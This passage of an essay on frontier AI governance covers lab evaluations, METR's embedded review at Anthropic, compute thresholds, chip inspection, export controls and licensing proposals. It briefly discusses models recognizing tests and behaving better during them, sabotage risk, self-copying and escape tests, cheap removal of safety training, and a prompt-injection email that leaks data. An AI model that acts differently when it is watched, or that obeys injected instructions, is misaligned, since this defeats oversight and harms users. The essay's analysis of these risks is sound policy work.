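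More worryingly, a model may recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Shevlane and colleagues compared training a model to pass safety tests with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. They recommended keeping some tests secret and studying a model's inner workings as well as its behavior, but neither fully solves the problem. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged as a limit of its case that models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

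The best reply to these objections is that evaluation was never supposed to be enough on its own. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that it would not catch every extreme risk, and warned that trusting it too much could lead a company to release a dangerous model. Companies can also monitor how people use a model after release and pay outsiders to attack its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that tries to get past the company's biological-weapons filters. Anthropic concluded that the system had met its goal of doing at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders who tried to do the same for rewards between April and September 2026.

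As models improve, evaluation results are becoming harder to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it decided that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was getting harder to rule out and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Its evidence included a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the survey too small and badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

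### Evaluators inside the labs

METR could find the miscounted answer because Anthropic had given it material that the public never saw. Giving outside reviewers such access is the most practical reply to the complaint that companies judge their own work. METR has long made that complaint itself. It wrote on an older version of its website that if an AI brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, the company that makes it cannot be the only one to decide whether to develop or release it.

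The outside reviews began on a small scale. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed a trial report on whether Claude might sabotage its users or developers. METR saw drafts with and without the confidential parts. A year later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can, however, make them remove some sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and less freedom to publish.

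On November 5, 2026, METR published its findings on whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks at the company. They looked at benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and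 including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI research counts as automated: the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, and AI could plausibly be responsible for much of the increase. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where it wrote that it might plausibly have passed a factor of two overall. METR calculated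 an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, according to a filing for its share sale cited in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic based the declaration on what it expected from future models, and still did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. METR may have hastened the declaration, but Anthropic had already warned investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

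Under the 2023 approach, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model crossed such a line before the required safeguards were ready. The consequences are now milder. Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on these models, and its two promises to delay can take effect. It also plans to keep records of all its critical AI development work and have AI check them for problems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a further plan for a policy on how fast AI development should proceed.

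Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it shares a building with some lab employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

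METR took no payment for the November assessment except free use of Anthropic's models, and it contradicted the company on a question that mattered a good deal just before a record share sale, so it doesn't seem to have been afraid of Anthropic. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because METR can criticize a decision but cannot stop it. Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR was free to disclose the removal and to describe in general terms what was missing.

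In mid-November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its own embedded assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A long delay could make a report much less useful, because a warning about a model does the most good before the model is released.

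## How did computing power become a subject of lab policy?

Evaluators can't test a model until it has been trained, and they need the company's permission to study it. Computing power is easier for outsiders to check, because developers have to plan large training runs in advance and the chips sit in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Governments could therefore use computing power to decide which developers to regulate, check that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model, or keep other countries from building one. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for all three uses.

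### OpenAI's early figures

Some of the first good data on compute came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated in May 2018 how much had gone into well-known AI systems. Their analysis, *AI and compute* (2018), estimated that the amount used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, as the power of computer chips traditionally did, it would have grown only sevenfold.

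OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of the same analysis, explains the two methods used to make the estimates. If a publication described a system in enough detail, the researchers counted the additions and multiplications needed to train it. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips did useful work a third of the time. For AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, the two methods gave results within 10% of each other.

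Amodei and Hernandez called compute "unusually quantifiable" compared with data and algorithms. They thought policymakers should prepare for much more capable AI but did not suggest regulating chips, which governance researchers were already considering. Three months earlier, Amodei had co-authored the report on malicious use, which raised the question of whether anyone could track the world's computing hardware.

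### Why researchers chose chips

Sastry and colleagues made the fullest case for compute governance in 2024. Their data showed that the computing power used to train AI models was doubling about every six months, slower than earlier estimates but still very fast. They argued that anything people can copy is hard to control, citing the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to an encryption algorithm. Chips are easier to control because, unlike datasets and research papers, they can't be downloaded and passed on.

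They list four properties that make chips easier to govern:

- Governments can detect large numbers of them. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs more than 25 megawatts of power, as well as industrial cooling and building permits.
- The owner can deny access. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can cut off a customer.
- Inspectors can measure them, because they can count the chips and look up how fast each one runs.
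- Very few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing them.

Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, which is also hard to produce and useful for both good and bad ends. They admit the comparison is imperfect, since an AI model has many more uses than enriched uranium. They also explain that regulating the use of AI would not be enough for the worst risks, because a copy of a trained model needs relatively few chips to run, and a thief could run one where no regulator would notice.

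The simplest policy Sastry and colleagues discussed would have developers and cloud companies report large training runs. Others would change the chips themselves. A chip could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its digital licence, or a training run could start only after several parties had approved it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues thought only extreme dangers might justify measures like these.

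Compute governance carries risks. Cloud records could reveal private information about customers, and a government file on who is training what would attract spies. A remote off switch would be useful to a hacker or an authoritarian government, and companies might try to use a powerful regulator to their own advantage. Compute governance would also gradually become less effective, because each year it takes fewer and cheaper operations to reach a given level of ability. Some dangerous systems may need little compute even now. For example, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 using one chip and $200.

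Their main safeguard is to exempt ordinary computers from the rules. They estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres. They also recommend yearly reviews of the rules and a right to challenge regulators in court. These safeguards would help in a country with independent courts, but a government that wanted to misuse an off switch could probably remove them.

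### A plan for inspecting chips

A rule about training is of little use if companies or countries can break it secretly. Yonadav Shavit, who later co-wrote the 2023 regulation paper, designed a way to catch them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, wanted it to work even against government hackers, and without revealing a company's secrets to the inspectors. It has four steps:

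1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in its memory and stores a digital fingerprint of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for the matching records. On computers that both sides trust, they rerun short stretches of the training to check that the records are genuine.
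4. Governments track every chip from the factory to its owner, so that nobody can build up a secret stockpile.

Inspectors don't have to check every chip, because one incriminating fingerprint is enough. If a share *q* of a company's chips hold one, inspectors who pick *s* chips will miss them all with a probability of (1 − *q*)^*s*. For a 90% chance of catching the company, they need:

*s* = log(0.1) / log(1 − *q*)

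Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and inspectors want to catch a forbidden run that lasts 30 days. Training a model the size of GPT-3 in that time would take about 120 of the chips at full speed. About 95% of these would have stored a fingerprint, so only about 0.1% of the company's chips would hold one, and inspectors would need to check some 2,000 chips a month. A run about 30 times larger, of 10²⁵ operations, would take roughly 3,800 chips, and about 60 checks would be enough. So the plan works best for the largest models, the ones Shavit most wanted to monitor.

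Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of this size across ten million chips, a guess at how many the world would have in the future. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Staffing is probably easier to solve than the technical problems. Nobody had a proven way to tell a genuine training record from a clever fake. Scientists use the same chips for other work, such as climate models, and the software could not reliably distinguish that work from AI training. Companies had also bought hundreds of thousands of chips that might lack the necessary security features. Shavit acknowledged all this and presented the plan as a list of problems for others to solve.

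### OpenAI's call for an international agency

On May 22, 2023, two months after Shavit's paper, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also proposed an inspectorate. They wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than people. This international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies used those systems. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this practical.

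António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The statement's acknowledgments are good evidence that OpenAI had contact with governance researchers. They include Miles Brundage and Jade Leung, who had both come to OpenAI from FHI, and Helen Toner of CSET, who was then on OpenAI's board. Since Brundage and Leung already worked at OpenAI, their help may show only that the company consulted its own policy staff. The acknowledgments do not include Shavit, and the nuclear comparison is obvious enough that OpenAI could have made it without Shavit's paper.

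The position required little of OpenAI, since the agency would oversee future systems and OpenAI did not want existing ones regulated as heavily. As a first step, companies could voluntarily start doing some of what the agency might one day require. Two years later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still argued for creating such an agency.

### Training-compute thresholds

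Governments moved faster on a simpler idea, the training-compute threshold, which is the number of operations used in training above which a developer has extra duties. Training compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

A common estimate is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The computer does one multiplication and one addition to run the model, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust it.

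GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations

Shavit gives almost the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³. Regulators usually write such numbers in FLOP, or "floating-point operations", the kind of arithmetic most AI training uses.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, over 300 times the number used to train GPT-3. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above this size, how they protected the models from theft, and what weaknesses they found by attacking the models in tests. The threshold was lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because such models might help someone design a weapon.

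The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, about 32 times the total used to train GPT-3. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose such a risk.

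Sastry and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the European threshold but a fifth of the American one.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, infer the purpose of each threshold from the models it covered. The American threshold was higher than any known model had reached, so it would give the government notice of the next generation. The European threshold covered a handful of existing models, which fits the Act's concern with models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

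It is unclear who picked the numbers. Anderljung and colleagues used 10²⁶ as an example in their paper on regulation three months before the executive order. The White House may have taken it from them, but a government that wanted a round number just above GPT-4's training compute would probably have chosen 10²⁶ anyway.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The number survived in state law, since California and New York both later used 10²⁶.

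Anthropic has since proposed its own threshold. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests that its proposed federal rules, including mandatory testing, should apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The financial conditions matter because 10²⁵ operations are no longer very expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the chip time at about $7 million in 2024, on optimistic assumptions. Without the conditions, Anthropic's proposal would cover many fairly small companies, but the conditions would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and says it might then make sense to introduce a threshold based on capabilities.

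### Are the thresholds becoming obsolete?

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on regulation, is one of the best-known critics of fixed compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that they are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Better algorithms are part of the problem because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they cut it by two thirds every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched a little over two years later with fewer than 10²⁵. The new model would be just as useful to someone making a weapon, but it would fall below both thresholds. A developer can also train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one and get similar abilities for much less compute.

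Training done after the main run also makes compute harder to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to ignore this extra training. It usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. They knew that these improvements could help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more compute in the main run, but did not expect them to move a model ahead by several generations. The AI Act's introductory text recommends counting the extra training. That now looks like the better approach, because developers have since used far more compute after the main run to teach models to reason.

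Neither way of counting covers the compute that a model uses when it answers a question. A model below the threshold might match one above it if it has much longer to think. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), this threatens to break the whole approach. The effect has limits, since a model as old as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more thinking. A rule that counted this compute would be much harder to enforce, because it would have to depend on how people used a model as well as on how a company had trained it.

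The thresholds may also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and 81 with more than 10²⁶. Many of these will be well behind the best models at the time. A regulator could raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, but would then miss more of the dangerous models trained with less compute.

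Supporters of compute thresholds concede much of this criticism. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Supporters mainly reply that a threshold should only determine which models get a closer look, and that tests and risk assessments should then determine what the developer has to do. Heim and Koessler compare this with American environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a pollutant leads to a fuller study. They thought Hooker had overlooked this limited role for thresholds.

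They also expect regulators to keep changing the threshold and to combine it with other measures, such as how many people use a model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can already adjust the threshold and classify a model below it as posing a systemic risk on other grounds.

Sastry and colleagues argue convincingly that compute thresholds can still cover the models that pose the newest dangers, even as training becomes more efficient. The same improvements that let a small company catch up with last year's best model also help the richest companies build a better one. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the most capable ones will come from a few large developers and will exceed the threshold. Society would then have some time to prepare before the same abilities became cheap to develop.

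The answer is weaker for dangers that persist. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, a similar model trained later by a small company could do the same, even if better models exist by then. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the most powerful models to build defences in the meantime. That may work for software, where companies can repair flaws before criminals find them, but it is harder to see how the world could prepare for a new disease so quickly.

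For now, compute thresholds are a reasonable way to identify the largest developers. But most people in the field could already name those developers, and the hard cases will increasingly be models that fall below the thresholds.

### Export controls on chips

Export controls discriminate by country, unlike thresholds, which apply to all developers above a certain size. In October 2022 the US government banned sales to China of the chips most useful for AI and restricted sales of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later.

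Governance researchers had reservations about the export controls. Sastry and colleagues use them as an example of compute governance, but say they don't mean to suggest that the policy is wise or effective. Without American chips, China has more reason to build its own supply chain, which would leave the United States with less control in the long run. Others replied that China had been trying to do so long before 2022. Shavit hoped that if the two governments could agree on acceptable uses, and inspections could check that Chinese companies kept to them, the United States might be able to lift some restrictions.

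In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei credits export controls with much of America's lead in AI and wants the government to expand and tighten them. He backs two bills as a good first step. OVERWATCH would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China, and MATCH would press allied countries to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking equipment. Amodei wants democracies to share chips freely with one another and deny them to their adversaries, because he thinks a country with powerful AI could easily defeat one without it.

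GovAI founder Allan Dafoe, CSET's first director Jason Matheny, and former Open Philanthropy grantmaker Nick Beckstead commented on drafts of the essay, according to its acknowledgments. People from the governance field were therefore still in touch with Amodei about policy in 2026, though they did not necessarily agree with him about China.

OpenAI and Google have been more cautious. Both sent comments to the White House in March 2025, after the Biden administration had issued its last export rules, which sorted countries into tiers. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers, with strict limits on China, but make it easier for friendly countries to buy American AI. Google accepted that some controls were needed but complained that the new rules overburdened American cloud companies.

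Nvidia has opposed the controls much more strongly. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had cost American companies sales and encouraged Chinese competitors to improve their own chips.

These positions fit the companies' commercial interests fairly well. Nvidia loses sales when the government restricts exports, and Google rents out computing power around the world. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, so tighter controls would hold back some of its rivals with little direct harm to its own business. Amodei may well be sincere about the military danger, but Anthropic gave up much less by supporting export controls than it would have by signing a windfall clause.

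## Why did labs ask for licensing, retreat from it and return to it?

Export controls mostly hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but a licensing law could stop any lab, including Anthropic, from selling its own models. That makes it surprising that any lab asked for one. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for licensing in the US Senate in May 2023, two months before the main research paper on the subject came out. Two years later he told another Senate committee that a system of government approval would be "disastrous", and OpenAI has not clearly asked for one since. Anthropic wanted compulsory safety tests in 2023, then spent about two years asking for little more than disclosure from AI developers. In 2026 it proposed letting the government block dangerous models. Google and Meta appear never to have wanted licences.

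### What the researchers proposed

Anderljung and colleagues thought frontier models needed their own rules for three reasons:

- Developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do. Overall performance improves smoothly with more computing power, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have appeared quite suddenly.
- Safeguards do not always work. For example, an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that make the recipient's AI assistant hand over private data.
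- Models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to a model called LLaMA, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

A regulator who only watched how hospitals or power companies used AI would miss much of this, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules for developing models as well as using them. Companies, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives would write safety standards, which could later become law. Regulators would use reports, audits and whistleblower protections to find out what developers were doing.

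"Frontier AI Regulation" then considers three ways to make developers comply, from the mildest to the strictest:

1. Developers voluntarily certify that they meet the standards.
2. A regulator punishes those who break the standards by naming them in public, fining them or, in very bad cases, shutting them out of the market.
3. A developer needs a licence before it releases a frontier model widely, and perhaps before it trains one.

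The paper argued that voluntary certification would probably be too weak on its own. Fines come after the harm, whereas a licence lets the government check a model first, as it does with new drugs. Licences for development are rarer, but the paper cited precedents. Americans need a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and most people who handle the most dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

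Proponents of licensing training argued that someone could steal a model before its release, and that a company might use a powerful model internally without ever selling it. Internal use became a much more pressing concern in 2026, when labs were using their models to help build the next ones.

The labs later put most of the paper's suggested standards into their own frameworks. The paper also listed stricter standards that frontier models might need in future, including avoiding large jumps in capability between generations of models. Amodei asked for something close to this three years later.

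"Frontier AI Regulation" argued that licences made sense only for the riskiest AI work, if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. It warned that licences might be an excessive burden for the models of 2023, that rules written too early could lock in bad practices, and that a regulator without enough experts might end up depending on the companies it was supposed to control. It also suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

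With so many conditions, an OpenAI employee could have signed the paper in good conscience and then opposed every licensing bill for years.

### Altman asked first

Altman made a more definite proposal to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke the licence of anyone who broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits, and tests for dangerous capabilities such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape.

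Microsoft published its own plan nine days later. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes its main proposals. A new regulator would license the release of powerful models and the data centres that train them. Developers would give advance notice of large training runs. Microsoft also wanted "safety brakes", so that the operator of a power grid, for example, could disconnect an AI system that misbehaved.

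Both companies spoke before the researchers published, but they may well have known about the paper. Its title page mentions a workshop on a draft but gives no date. A paper with 24 authors usually takes months, so some version probably existed by May. Two of its main writers worked at OpenAI, and Eric Horvitz, another author, was Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Altman's vocabulary also suggests some contact, since ARC Evals had already tested GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself, and the main paper on such tests came out about a week after he testified.

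None of this shows that Altman or Microsoft got the idea of licensing from the draft. The published paper cites the May hearing in a footnote, so its authors were also following what Altman said. The same footnote quotes Jason Matheny, CSET's first director and by then head of the RAND Corporation, who also wanted a licensing regime. Licensing is also a familiar idea, since governments already license banks, airlines and power stations. In a January 2022 poll, 52% of respondents supported approving certain AI systems in advance, as the US government does with drugs. Altman's own policy staff probably shaped his proposal, but he could have thought of it without them.

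He also wanted narrower licensing than his testimony might suggest. Six days later, in OpenAI's statement on superintelligence, he and two colleagues wrote that companies should be free to develop less capable models without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They did not say exactly how capable a model must be to need a licence.

Google disagreed with OpenAI and Microsoft. In comments to the Commerce Department that June, it opposed a "Department of AI". It wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their own industries, with advice from NIST, the government's standards institute.

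Anthropic's position was in between. It asked the Commerce Department for more funding for research on testing and a way for developers to report large training runs. In July Amodei went further and told the Senate that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, which is not very different from requiring a licence. He compared the models to cars and airplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if they are badly designed.

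### The retreat

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on how the United States could win the AI race. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a heavy-handed process in which AI needed prior government approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous", but that he could accept a single, light-touch federal framework.

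Cruz's question was more or less a leading one, and slightly unfair to the Europeans, whose AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. So Altman was not exactly rejecting his own 2023 proposal, but he did not defend it either.

Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, and DeepSeek had shown how close Chinese developers were to American ones. In March 2025 OpenAI had suggested to the White House that companies should work with the federal government voluntarily. Altman may sincerely have become more worried about China than about unlicensed models. But in 2023 he had argued that licences should begin once models became capable enough, and by 2025 they were much more capable, so by his own argument the case for licences had become stronger.

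Anthropic retreated more quietly. Amodei explained the retreat in June 2026 in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it was less sure what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A law written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the real danger. Anthropic therefore decided to support transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. That information could help legislators write a better law later.

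This argument is reasonable, and much like the caution in "Frontier AI Regulation", but it doesn't quite fit the order of events. Amodei had asked for compulsory tests in July 2023, when the risks were even less clear than in 2025, though he did tell the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. If uncertainty was the reason for asking only for transparency, he should have asked for that first and for more later.

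In the same essay, Amodei gives another reason, which explains the timing better. Anthropic seems to have asked for what it thought it could get. He writes that most policymakers and companies wanted to leave AI alone, and that transparency laws and chip controls "felt like all that was possible".

### Anthropic's 2026 framework

Amodei thinks Claude Mythos Preview settled whether the risks were real, and that it is time for binding rules. He returned to the airplane comparison from 2023 and suggested the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, as a model for regulating AI.

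Anthropic set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply only to large developers, defined by the combination of training compute and money described earlier. They would cover biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen any of the other three.

A covered developer would have to:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify every year that it had done so
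- publish test results with each major new model, and a report on its overall risks at least every six months
- report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model, to the government within 15 days
- protect its models from thieves and disloyal employees
- hire at least one independent evaluator

The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the company. It would see the full risk report, including anything the company had removed from the public version, and publish its own review. METR was already doing something close to this at Anthropic, so Anthropic was partly asking for a law to make its competitors do the same.

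Anthropic is less certain about how the government should stop a dangerous model, and offers a menu of options. Under the main one, a government agency could step in if:

1. the developer had not completed and published its reports
2. the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
3. the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly
4. the developer or the evaluator had found that the models posed a significant risk of catastrophe, even with their safeguards

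The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer had fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

Anthropic also suggests several ways to keep the agency from abusing its power. The agency might have to sue the developer and let a court decide, with temporary emergency measures if a catastrophe seemed imminent. It might be allowed to act only on the four violations above, not on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly to a court.

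This falls short of licensing in the strict sense, because a developer that had done its paperwork could release a model without approval unless the government found a reason to stop it. A licence would require the developer to first give the government a reason to approve the release. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, which is likely to be often.

The limits on the agency would also make the evaluator very powerful. If officials cannot act on their own judgment, a lenient evaluator could protect a dangerous model by concluding that the risk was low. Anthropic recognizes that companies might seek out lenient evaluators. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the good ones to developers at random, and that the industry could pay them from a common fund. These measures would help, but Anthropic presents them as possibilities, and the plan would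 be much weaker without them.

### Where "regulatory markets" came from

In his June essay, Amodei suggests that a government agency could do the testing, or that the government could authorize and inspect private organizations that do it. He calls the second option a "regulatory markets" approach.

The term comes from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Toronto who also advised OpenAI. They thought governments would struggle to keep up with AI because companies had most of the expertise. In their scheme, the government decides what results it wants, such as an acceptable rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. Competition should lead the regulators to find cheaper and better methods, and the government can take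 away the licence of any regulator that is too lenient with its customers.

The idea probably reached Anthropic through Clark, who left OpenAI to help found the company. Oxford had little influence on the idea, since Hadfield had already proposed private regulators for other industries and Clark, her co-author, worked at a lab from the start.

Anthropic has dropped part of the market approach, though. If the government assigns evaluators at random and a common fund pays them, companies cannot choose their evaluators, so evaluators have no customers to win. That removes evaluators' main incentive to be lenient, but also much of the competition that Clark and Hadfield were counting on.

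### What the other companies want

In November 2026 Pielemeier and colleagues compared the main policy statements of five companies:

| Company | What would happen before a release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A government agency could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent evaluators, perhaps assigned at random |
| OpenAI | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would become the government's main testing body | Independent audits, which every state law should require |
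| Google | The developer would certify to a new body, FARO, that a much more capable model met the rules | Annual audits by established audit firms |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator would license the model | Testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | No review; developers would give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training | None mentioned |

OpenAI does not say whether CAISI could halt a release. OpenAI may want to avoid a fight with the White House, or it may not have decided. The omission is noticeable because in 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could withdraw a company's licence.

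The industry would fund Google's proposed Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), and the government would supervise it. Google wants developers to certify their own models and does not want officials to have a general power to block them. Auditors would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own process, so a company with a poor process could still pass.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects review before release altogether. He thinks delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. His alternative would let officials see models earlier than most of the other plans would, but they could only object to what they saw.

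Of the three frontier labs, only Anthropic has explicitly asked for a government power to block models. Microsoft wanted something stronger, but its plan is more than three years old.

### Permission without a licensing law

While the companies were discussing what a regulator should be allowed to do, the Trump administration began deciding who could use their models, though it had not planned to. Trump had rejected an earlier draft order for voluntary reviews of new models. Lawfare reports a fear that such reviews could become licensing, while one source said more simply that Trump "just hates regulation".

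On June 2, 2026, he signed an order after all. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. According to Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences, permits or advance clearance.

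Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had been released that same week. Anthropic had to withdraw both and could not restore them until July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that later in June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted.

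The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the result as "de facto licensing" that is voluntary in name only. This seems right, because a company that has watched the government pull a competitor's product off the market is unlikely to feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

It is a strange kind of licensing, however, because the rules are secret. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Two months later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who was allowed to read it. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, complained of an "almost vibes-based system" and said the administration had not hired the experts it needed.

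Anderljung and colleagues thought the government should develop public standards and hire experts first, and consider licences later if the danger justified them. The administration instead started with the power to stop a release. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking, which is how the public and the courts usually get a say. It is hard to give the researchers much blame or credit for this approach.

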